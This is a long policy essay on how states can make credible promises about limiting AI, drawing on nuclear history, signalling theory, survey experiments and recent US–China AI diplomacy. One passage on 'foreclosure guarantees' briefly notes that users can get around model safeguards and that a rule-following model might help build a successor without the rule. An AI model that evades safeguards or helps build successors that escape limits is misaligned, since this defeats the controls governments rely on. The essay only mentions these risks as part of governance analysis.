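O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* takes its title and opening example from a proposal US President Eisenhower made in December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He also hoped the contributions would reduce the stocks available for bombs.

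Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Sceptical Soviet leaders were therefore right to ask how much the United States would be sacrificing. While the programme developed, the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised a different objection in 1954. He warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that peaceful reactors would also produce material for bombs, and that the plan could spread it around the world. Molotov had his own reasons for resisting an American initiative, but he was right that reactors produce such material.

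Washington went ahead mostly through separate deals with dozens of countries. It helped them buy research reactors and trained their scientists. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, it also released a large amount of secret information, including work on separating plutonium from used fuel. The programme won considerable goodwill and led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957, but the agency never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described.

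India's nuclear programme shows how sharing technology could go wrong. Canada supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. The donors could not take back what India's scientists had learned. Political scientists disagree about how much civilian help has contributed to weapons programmes in general, since most countries that received it never built a bomb.

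The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict exports. India had already rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and now it found the technology harder to buy. More than fifty years later, when Washington cut off Fable and Mythos, a commentary in Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* argued that each of those earlier denials had pushed India towards building its own technology.

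## Why might even a sincere commitment be doubted?

Other states may doubt even a sincere commitment because a later government could abandon it. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress restricted by law nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. American deliveries eventually stopped, and France took over in 1982. The officials who signed the agreement had probably meant to keep it, but a later Congress had other priorities.

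A sceptical state that receives an AI proposal has to judge whether the proposer is sincere now and will still keep its word in ten years. A costly signal can help answer the first question without answering the second.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

States make threats to show how much they are willing to fight for something, and offer reassurance to show that their aims are compatible with another state's. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder to make credible than a threat, though not impossible. He draws on existing theory and historical examples, and acknowledges that only evidence can settle how often states use each kind of signal.

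Even a sincere commitment can be doubted, partly because the balance of power changes. A weak state has to behave well towards stronger ones, whatever it wants. If it expects to grow stronger, it has even more reason to do so, because an alarmed rival might hold it back. American observers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, as it would have done even if it planned to overturn them later. Threats don't have this weakness, since a rising state that is willing to fight today will probably be more willing tomorrow.

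Yoder thinks other states worry less about the intentions of a declining power, because it has already shown how it behaves at the height of its strength. This would offer little reassurance about the United States if AI gave it more power than it has ever had, because its past behaviour would then be a poor guide. Washington currently needs Taiwanese factories, foreign customers and Chinese minerals, so abandoning an AI agreement would hurt it. The harm might be very small once AI had made it less dependent on all of them. Poorer countries could have the same doubt about China, which wants their membership in its new AI organisation now but may not need it later.

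Reassurance can also be dangerous for a sincere state, because it usually means giving up some strength, for example by cutting forces or by buying defensive weapons when offensive ones would work better. This exposes the state to third parties as well as to the rival it wants to reassure. By contrast, a state that means to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it in public, since it doesn't expect to back down. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement has to favour the other side to be convincing, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself.

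If the United States accepted a cap on training runs to reassure China, American labs would have to obey it even if a third country stayed outside the agreement and kept training larger models. That could make the cap too risky even for a government motivated by safety, and its refusal would then look like a protectionist government's. An escape clause could suspend the cap if an outsider exceeded it, but a protectionist government could then use a doubtful report about a foreign data centre as an excuse to leave.

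Finally, other states may not know which concern led a government to act. Yoder's example is China's pursuit of territory in the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares a great deal about shipping and much less about Chinese identity, so it can't tell how worried to be. A hostile state has an incentive to give the least alarming explanation, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

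American controls on chip exports are ambiguous because they could be meant to delay dangerous AI, weaken the Chinese army, punish repression or protect American companies. India would care most about whether the United States might one day hold back Indian industry, and it can learn little about that from controls on China. Cooperative acts can be just as hard to interpret. China's registration of AI models, for example, also serves censorship.

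The ambiguity can also make a state look worse than it is. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to Americans than to the British. Once the United States prevailed, the two countries turned out to agree on most larger questions. Beijing might likewise mistake controls that Washington adopted because of Taiwan for a plan to dominate AI.

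### A promise not to threaten other states' survival

The obstacles are even greater if AI could give one country overwhelming power. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such power to threaten their survival. The United States could keep that promise while building AI as powerful as it liked, and could break it without violating any safety rule, so it differs from a promise to limit AI. They worry most that a frightened rival might start a war before American AI was ready.

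Patell and Guest describe two problems. The power shift problem is that a penalty that deters the United States today may not deter it once it has powerful AI. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, losing the same sum would hurt far less. Other governments might also be unable to punish a country that no longer needed them. The type shift problem is that the government itself may change. Voters can replace its leaders, and leaders who were sincere when they made a promise may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

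Their model shows why spending money at the start would not solve either problem. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and that the rival will start one unless the United States pays for a signal. A restrained United States would gain nothing from dominating its rival later, while an aggressive one would gain 50. These numbers are invented, but the result follows from the model.

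| Price of the signal | Would a restrained state pay to avoid war? | Would an aggressive state pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes, because war would cost it 10 | Yes, because it would still gain 45 by dominating its rival |
| 20 | No, because war would be cheaper | Yes, because it would still gain 30 |
| 70 | No | No, because it would lose 20 and war would cost only 10 |

No cost would deter an aggressive state from sending the signal without also deterring a restrained one, because the aggressive state has more to gain from peace. Spreading the cost over time does not solve this problem if the state must bear it however it uses its power.

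A penalty for breaking the promise works differently, because it can bind the United States without revealing its motives. If the penalty were 30, an aggressive state would make the promise, break it and still gain 20. A penalty of 60 would make even an aggressive state keep its word, so both kinds of state would make the promise. Patell and Guest find one exception, which is that an aggressive state might refuse the promise if it feared leaving its advantage unused even more than it feared war.

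The type shift problem can undo this result. Suppose the rival is sure the present government is restrained, but thinks a later one may turn aggressive and escape the penalty. If the rival would lose 100 under domination and 10 in a war, it should attack as soon as it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. A 3 per cent yearly risk that American intentions will worsen passes that threshold in about three and a half years.

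Real governments would be much less certain about all this. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can confer such dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use that dominance aggressively. If the rival put these chances at 50, 60 and 50 per cent, it would put the chance of all three at 15 per cent. Lowering only the last figure to 30 per cent would reduce that to 9 per cent, below the point at which the rival would attack. A promise can therefore be useful without being completely convincing, and it may need to last only until the rival catches up.

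### When the prize is smaller

A country that suspects the United States of protectionism has less to fear, because it is deciding whether to accept a limit on AI, not whether to start a war. A protectionist state also hopes to win less than permanent dominance, such as a few more years of high profits and military advantage.

Fearon, whose work on tying hands and sinking costs appeared in 1997, argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI would give a country limited power over nuclear-armed rivals. A nuclear state can hide, move and multiply its weapons, he writes, and an attacker could never properly test a plan to destroy them all at once. He adds that no missile defence would stop every bomb, since an enemy could smuggle some in. If he is right, neither the United States nor China could use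 AI to coerce the other very far. But his argument doesn't reassure countries without nuclear weapons, and it would make promises easier to believe only if leaders accepted it. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do.

The cost of AI limits can also differ more between the two kinds of state than the model of restraint allows. In the model, a signal costs both kinds the same, so the one with more to gain can always bear at least as high a cost as the other. An equal cap costs a protectionist state more than a safety-motivated one (8 against 2 in the earlier example), so it can still distinguish them. The result for sunk costs therefore applies to a testing laboratory or an aid fund, which costs both kinds of state about the same, but not necessarily to a cap.

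However, if leaders in Washington think that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, a protectionist government might value being believed at 50, in which case it would accept the cap and plan to abandon it later. A sceptical state can therefore learn more from the incumbent's concessions when the incumbent thinks the prize is smaller.

The type shift problem also applies to protectionism, but a mistake would usually do less damage. Suppose a sceptical state gains 4 in safety if the incumbent keeps to an agreement, and loses 6 in delayed development if the incumbent breaks it. The sceptical state should accept if it puts the chance of a breach below 40 per cent. At a risk of 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would reach 40 per cent after about 17 years. The sceptical state could also resume training larger models after a breach, although it might have fallen further behind by then.

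### Three American reversals

The record of American policy suggests a yearly risk much higher than 3 per cent, at least for promises that depend on a president. The White House changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and new presidents cancelled several commitments that are relevant to AI limits.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It led to a requirement that companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP report the work to the government and share their safety test results. The duty was modest, but it applied to the most advanced American labs. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

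Biden's AI diffusion rule was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department issued it a week before he left office. It let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, limited sales to most other countries and kept the existing barriers against China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Many of the countries whose purchases it would have limited welcomed the decision.

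Those countries could not rely on the new policy either. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced chips that covers data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. All five had been in the diffusion rule's middle group. Within two years Washington had restricted their access to chips, relaxed the restrictions and started to tighten them again.

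The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the clearest warning to other governments that a later president can abandon an American commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Obama made the deal without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Before the deal was finished, forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

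Trump said he wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but he thought the 2015 nuclear deal was a bad way to do it. A new government can therefore break a promise without having more aggressive aims than the last one. A state that has already made concessions in return for the promise may be harmed about as much as if the new government's aims were more aggressive.

These cases are all reversals, so they don't show how often the United States breaks its promises. The Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved in 1988, has survived every change of president since. Other governments can sometimes see a reversal coming, as they could when Trump campaigned against both Biden's AI order and the Iran deal. A sceptical state should therefore ask whether the opposition party supports an American promise, as well as whether the president means it.

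Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, which may make its policy steadier. But poorer countries that depend on Chinese AI have few institutions to appeal to if he changes his mind, and they don't know what his successor will want.

### What Trump said about guardrails

American policy can also seem to shift under one president. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). That month he also told an audience by telephone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Two weeks after the post, he signed the voluntary Accord with AI companies.

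After his party lost the midterm elections in November, Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026), and he was willing to work with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also claimed that China had no guardrails, although it registers and tests models. A president who believes China has no guardrails will tend to see any American limit as a one-sided sacrifice.

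On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while Business Standard gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Opposing globalist regulation would rule out international control but leave room for strict American laws, whereas opposing robust regulation would seem to rule out both.

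Trump's statements are less contradictory than they look, because in most of them he accepts precautions as long as they don't threaten the American lead. A protectionist president would take this position, and so would one who cared about safety but feared China more. Either way, a foreign government would have little reason to expect him to keep a cap on American labs while Chinese labs caught up.

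At their meeting, Trump assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He may have been sincere, but his term ends in January 2029, so a five-year cap that began in 2027 would be in force mostly under another president.

### Who would punish a broken promise?

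Backing down from a threat can make a leader look weak to voters at home, while breaking a promise to a rival may make the leader look strong. Yoder argues that the public often has hawkish views and would not punish a leader much for breaking such a promise. He cites survey experiments in which people punished leaders less for broken assurances than for broken threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all.

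American politics fit this argument. Some members of Congress want stricter export controls, so a president who had promised China more chips would probably face more criticism for keeping the promise than for breaking it.

Allies could punish a broken promise by taking their business elsewhere. Yoder notes that this works only if the allies matter to the state and can credibly threaten to leave. After the Commerce Department cut off access to American models in June 2026, many U.S. allies still wanted guaranteed access, which suggests that their threat to leave would be weak for now.

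Promises about AI safety may have an advantage here over most promises to rivals. A cap on American labs would also protect Americans, so voters who feared AI might object if a president dropped it, even if they didn't care what China thought. Trump's friendlier remarks about guardrails after losing the midterms may be a sign of such pressure, though one interview is not much evidence. A leading state that wants others to believe it will keep its limits should therefore present them first as a promise to its own citizens. A promise to relax chip controls would not have this support.

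### What would make a promise last

The remedies differ in how much a later government would have to do to escape its predecessor's promise.

| Remedy | Status in December 2026 | How a later government could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | In common use | Sign another order |
| Law | In common use, but no American law caps training | Repeal it or decline to enforce it |
| Ratified treaty | Long used in arms control, but none caps AI training | Give notice and leave |
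| Assets in escrow | Used for money, untried for AI limits | Accept the loss or recover the assets by force |
| Chips that enforce a cap | Speculative | Build or keep chips without the restriction |
| Small reciprocal steps | Begun between the United States and China | Stop taking them |

A law is harder to undo than an executive order because a president needs Congress to repeal it. But a president can refuse to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the reprieve for about a year. An AI law would be harder to ignore if it let companies, states or citizens sue when the government failed to enforce it.

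A commitment may also be doubted because of its wording. Patell and Guest want to strengthen Congress's control over the use of force, but they warn that one past bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside such a law because it could involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a US treaty, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate again. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. In 2023 Congress passed a law, so far untested, that forbids a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, which would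 reassure other states more than the treaty alone.

With escrow, a government that broke its promise would lose money whatever voters thought. Governments have some experience with this. When Iran released its American hostages in 1981, Algeria acted as the intermediary for billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. Part of the money went into an account that paid American claims against Iran, and Iran had to refill it when the balance fell too low. But Iran was the weaker country and provided the collateral, whereas an AI agreement would need the United States to put its own assets at risk.

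Patell and Guest see three difficulties with a deposit of assets. If the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break its promise the next day. The deposit might be too small to deter a country that AI had made much richer. And a country with overwhelming military power might take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American AI chips in another country indefinitely. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

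The deposit needed to back a training cap looks more manageable than the one needed to back a promise about national survival. A deposit of 290,000 H100 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, would be worth about $5 billion a year at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. If breaking the cap would earn American companies $20 billion a year, the deposit would have to be at least four times as large. The host would also need to withstand American pressure, and American chips abroad would be easier to spy on. Some are already in foreign data centres, but no known agreement lets the host confiscate them if the United States breaks a promise about AI.

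The most reliable remedy would be to remove the option of cheating, since it would then matter less who was in power. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, whoever asks. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users can often get around a model's safeguards, and a developer with the weights can remove them. Even a model that obeys the rule might help build a successor that doesn't, or do harmless-looking research that could lead to new weapons.

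A training cap would be easier to build into hardware than a ban on aggression. Patell and Guest similarly compare a weapon that works only in a certain area, which has to detect its location, with one that fires only in self-defence, which has to determine who started the war. A chip that enforced a cap would mainly have to count operations and detect when it was part of a larger run. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible versions of this hardware could take several years to develop. Older chips without the restriction would remain in use, and inspectors would have to watch for new unrestricted ones. If the cap were badly set, governments would also need a joint procedure for changing it, which a determined incumbent might learn to abuse.

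The Iran deal contained a simpler automatic penalty. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest cite this as a precedent for automatic penalties. But the sanctions could only fall on Iran, and the United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the deal. In an AI agreement, sceptical states should insist that some automatic penalties apply to the incumbent.

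Small reciprocal steps are the only remedy in the table that the United States and China have begun to use with each other on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to start a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to discuss how to test models before release. He did not say whether the channel was working. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an incident and who would respond on each side. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

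Such steps reveal little about motive, because a protectionist state would also want to hear about a dangerous incident in China. Cooperation on one issue also doesn't guarantee cooperation on another. But these steps do limit the damage from a change of government. If a sceptical state would lose 20 by accepting a whole agreement that the incumbent then broke, dividing the agreement into ten equal steps could reduce the loss from any one betrayal to 2. The United States and China already do this in trade. VOA reports that in November China extended its suspension of a tariff on American goods by only two months. Regular talks also give each side fresh evidence of whether the other's aims have changed.

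A protectionist state could still take the easy steps and then refuse any that would reduce its lead. The steps that reduce the incumbent's lead should therefore come early, before it has received most of what it wants. This is difficult when the incumbent is also the stronger party and can refuse to begin.

Sceptical states can also protect themselves. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising power take some precautions however well that power behaves. A pretender then has less to gain, because good behaviour no longer removes all opposition. Suppose being believed is worth 5 to a safety-motivated incumbent and 10 to a protectionist one, and they would lose 2 and 8 respectively by accepting a cap. Both would accept it. If other countries kept building some computing power and models of their own, being believed might be worth only 3 and 6, and the protectionist state would refuse. If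 they prepared so thoroughly that the values fell to 1.5 and 3, the safety-motivated state would refuse too.

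## How have suspicious governments and publics read costly concessions?

Experiments and Cold War history suggest that people respond to costly concessions, but less than signalling theory predicts, and that the most suspicious people respond least. Nearly all of this evidence concerns soldiers and weapons, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### Kydd's theory in the laboratory

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known theory of how distrustful states can reassure each other. Kydd (2000) argued that costly signals can do this if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Unlike Spence's job market model, where only the applicant sends a signal, Kydd's model has both sides send one, and each can exploit the other.

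In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model with volunteers at Purdue University. Some players were benign, meaning that they earned most when both sides cooperated. Others were hostile and earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was benign. They chose twice whether to cooperate, each time without knowing what their partner was choosing.

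In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents if they exploited a cooperator, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing if they were exploited. For hostile players, the first two amounts were reversed. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by some factor, so it could matter less or more than the second.

Suppose a player thinks there is a one in three chance that the partner is benign, that benign partners cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't, and that everyone trusts a player who has cooperated. The player's expected earnings over both rounds are as follows.

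| First-round stakes, compared with the second round | Benign player: cooperates first / defects first | Hostile player: cooperates first / defects first | What the first round reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $0.62 / $0.42 | $0.60 / $0.44 | Little, because hostile players gain by pretending |
| Equal | $0.89 / $0.78 | $0.78 / $0.89 | The player's type |
| Double | $1.22 / $1.22 | $1.00 / $1.44 | Little, because benign players no longer gain by cooperating |

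Kydd concluded that some level of first-round stakes will always separate the two types, however little the states trust each other. Less trust calls for a smaller first step, but it also narrows the range of steps that work. With these payoffs and a one in three chance that the partner is benign, the first round has to be worth between 67 and 200 per cent of the second. If the chance is one in ten, it has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent. Governments can't measure the stakes of an AI agreement nearly that precisely.

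The experiment had 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, who played many games with changing partners. The results were in the direction Kydd's theory predicted. Hostile players sent more than 40 per cent of the cooperative signals when first-round stakes were lowest, but only about 15 per cent when they were highest. Participants noticed the difference and trusted the costlier signals more. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

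Under most of the conditions in the experiment, the model predicted that two benign players would always cooperate in the second round, but at the best level of stakes they did so only a little over 40 per cent of the time. Even when each player had a two in three chance of being benign, the figure never rose above 54 per cent. When the chance was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in 60 to 80 per cent of games, even at intermediate stakes.

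Many players were too pessimistic. Benign players refused to cooperate in 43 per cent of the cases where, given how others actually behaved, cooperating would have left them better off. When their partners cooperated, these players' trust rose by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for benign players who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. Practice didn't help, since players behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the beginning.

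The students in the experiment were playing for a dollar and may not have behaved as foreign ministers would. Yoder and Haynes think officials might reason better, which would bring the results closer to the theory. But officials also risk much more by trusting the wrong government. The experiment also deliberately used conditions that favoured cooperation, such as a two in three chance that the other side meant well, which real rivals seldom start with.

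### Why sceptics move least

Unlike people in the laboratory, who all knew the odds, people in politics start with opinions about a rival. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Costly signals had the greatest effect on people who needed the least reassurance, so opinions moved further apart. They attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that fits their beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't.

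Opinions can diverge for a while even without this bias, as they did in the earlier example of an ally and a rival, but more signals would bring them together. Suppose the rival initially put the chance of sincerity at 0.05. It would think sincerity more likely than not after three independent signals, if a sincere state was 3.5 times as likely to send each one than an insincere state. If motivated reasoning led the rival to treat each signal as only 1.2 times as likely to come from a sincere state, it would need seventeen signals.

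People also tend to give bad news more weight than good, which psychologists call negativity bias. Kim (2022) found that Americans read the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as hostile, but did not read the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. This is partly reasonable, because soldiers who have gone home can return, and a government that calls them up probably plans to use them. If foreign governments judge AI policy the same way, one new round of chip controls could outweigh several American concessions.

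### Closing bases in the Arctic

In another pair of survey experiments, in April and May 2021, researchers tested whether larger concessions can overcome distrust of the leader who makes them. They gave 4,575 American adults a scenario set in 2027, in which Russia's president closes military bases in the Arctic and says he wants to find common ground. Some respondents read that he was a hawk with a reputation for preferring military solutions, and others read that he was a dove who preferred diplomacy. All respondents then said whether the United States should close some of its own Arctic bases in return.

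| Bases at the start | Bases Russia closes | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 9, Russia 7 | 1 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States 9, Russia 7 | 5 | 45% | 12 points |
| United States 7, Russia 9 | 1 | 18% | Under 3 points, perhaps due to chance |
| United States 7, Russia 9 | 7 | 44% | 6 points |

The larger concession won more support in both cases, but the increase was much greater when the United States started behind (26 points against 8). In that case, closing one base still left Russia ahead by eight to seven, and most Americans didn't want to fall further behind. Those who thought the Russian leader was sincere were only 5 points more likely to support closing American bases. When Russia closed seven bases, giving the United States the advantage, they were 22 points more likely to. Respondents were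 therefore reacting to the balance of power as well as to his motives.

A state without frontier AI is like the weaker side in this experiment. If the United States offered a sincere concession that left its lead almost intact, such a state might believe the offer and still refuse to accept limits.

A large concession did not help hawks more than doves, although the researchers had expected it to because hawks have more suspicion to overcome. After a small concession in the version where the United States started ahead, respondents were 31 points more likely to think that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. After a large concession, the gap was still 28 points. Earlier studies had found that hawks can more easily persuade their own citizens to accept peace. A hawkish American president might therefore be the best able to get AI limits through Congress but the hardest for Beijing to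 believe.

### From American respondents to foreign officials

Survey respondents read a few paragraphs about an invented leader and never live with the result, whereas officials have advisers and intelligence reports. These differences may affect their reactions less than one would expect. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much the two groups differ. In a survey of members of Israel's parliament, he and two colleagues found that costly signals worked on politicians too. The politicians' general views of foreign policy affected how credible they found the signals more than their military or political experience did. The survey was about a state's willingness to fight, so it is weaker evidence about reassurance.

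Officials usually decide in groups, which may make them harder to reassure. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups changed their assessment of a rival's resolve less than individuals did after receiving new information. In separate experiments, groups were as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Officials in Beijing could therefore value an offer of inspections less because it came from the United States.

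Kertzer, Brutger and Quek surveyed people in the United States and China and found that respondents, especially in China, tended to miss how their own country's defensive measures looked to the other side. Asking people to take the other country's perspective often made them favour escalation, so explaining American fears to a Chinese audience might backfire. But the respondents were members of the public, and China's leaders may be more suspicious or better informed.

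None of these experiments included Indian or Brazilian respondents. Indian and Brazilian officials do not regard the United States as a military enemy, so reactive devaluation may affect them less. They worry more about depending on foreign technology and losing the chance to develop their own, and a scenario about Russian bases can't show what would relieve those worries.

### Gorbachev stops testing

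Experiments also can't show what happens when a government makes one concession after another for years. The Soviet Union did this after Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987. Soviet weapons designers lost about a year and a half of testing, during which the United States carried out more than twenty tests.

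The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. It said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, could start again whenever it liked, and might cheat with small explosions. These objections were reasonable, but the administration also wanted to keep testing its own weapons, so it had a reason to refuse to join even if it believed Gorbachev.

Gorbachev then addressed the objection about cheating. In July 1986, American seismologists began setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. This was a considerable loss of secrecy for a government that had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, though the instruments revealed little about weapon designs.

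The Soviet concession hardly moved the president's advisers, and the White House didn't change its policy. But the concession persuaded many legislators, and the visit helped supporters of a test ban in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped and accepted monitoring. The House dropped the measure in October, shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

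### Missiles and troops

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, cost Moscow more. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile plants. Reagan said at the ceremony that, unlike earlier treaties, this one "didn't simply codify the status quo" (quoted in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*).

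*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) examines how American officials judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War. Bowen reports that American assessments of Soviet intentions began to soften in 1986, and that Reagan's own view did not really change until 1987, after he had met Gorbachev several times. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in 1988 whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire, he said he had been talking about another era. But the change was mainly in his opinion of Gorbachev, since he thought no better of communism.

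Critics of the treaty complained that it left the Soviet Union with far more troops and tanks in Europe than the West had, while removing missiles that had helped offset this advantage. Gorbachev answered this complaint at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years, and to withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in return. According to Bowen, the cuts were 20 per cent larger than the most Western governments had demanded in years of negotiations.

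The cuts were also politically dangerous for Gorbachev. The head of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, and much of the leadership opposed large reductions. Gorbachev won their consent by describing his plan in general terms and leaving out the numbers. Bowen argues that governments look for this kind of risk. On his theory, Washington believed Soviet concessions when a leader endangered his own position at home to make them, and found them less convincing when they hurt only the country as a whole.

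American officials believed that Gorbachev meant what he said, but they worried that hardliners might overthrow him and reverse his policies. President-elect George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought that Reagan had let a personal friendship influence his judgement. They began 1989 with a long review of policy towards Moscow instead of responding to the cuts. The political risk that made Gorbachev look sincere also made his promises look fragile, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

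Bowen dates the start of Bush's change of mind to his meeting with Gorbachev in Malta in December 1989, a year after the speech. By then, Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February, and communist governments across eastern Europe had begun to fall in the autumn without the Soviet army intervening. A leader who meant to keep the Soviet empire would have found this restraint almost impossible to accept, so it was much better evidence of Gorbachev's aims than a speech. It also helped with Bush's other worry, because the hardliners had strong reason to act and had not yet done so.

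### Which features went with belief?

Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev's strategy, and Bowen says that many signalling theorists treat Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations as a turning point. The sequence of concessions fits the theory fairly well. Concessions that a hostile leader could easily have made, such as a pause in testing, changed few minds in the White House, while later ones that gave up real military advantages changed more. But in Kydd's model, observers who see the same signals should revise their beliefs in the same direction, and Reagan and Bush still disagreed about the same concessions at the end of 1988.

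The historian Stephan Kieninger puts more emphasis on diplomacy. He describes how Secretary of State George Shultz used arms control talks to build confidence continuously, so that Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other through a series of good experiences. This could explain why Reagan, who had done the negotiating, was reassured before Bush was. It also fits the timing of Bush's change of mind, though his meeting with Gorbachev in Malta came less than a month after the Berlin Wall opened, and nobody can say which event mattered more.

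An earlier Soviet concession helps show how much size mattered. In January 1960, Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million people, about a third of the total and more than twice as many as Gorbachev later promised to cut. President Eisenhower's advisers largely accepted the figures, and CIA director Allen Dulles explained the motives quite accurately. Khrushchev wanted workers for the civilian economy and believed missiles could replace soldiers. Washington gave nothing in return and kept asking for inspections. That May, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that Eisenhower had sent to learn about Soviet missiles. Khrushchev suspended the cuts the following year, during a crisis over Berlin.

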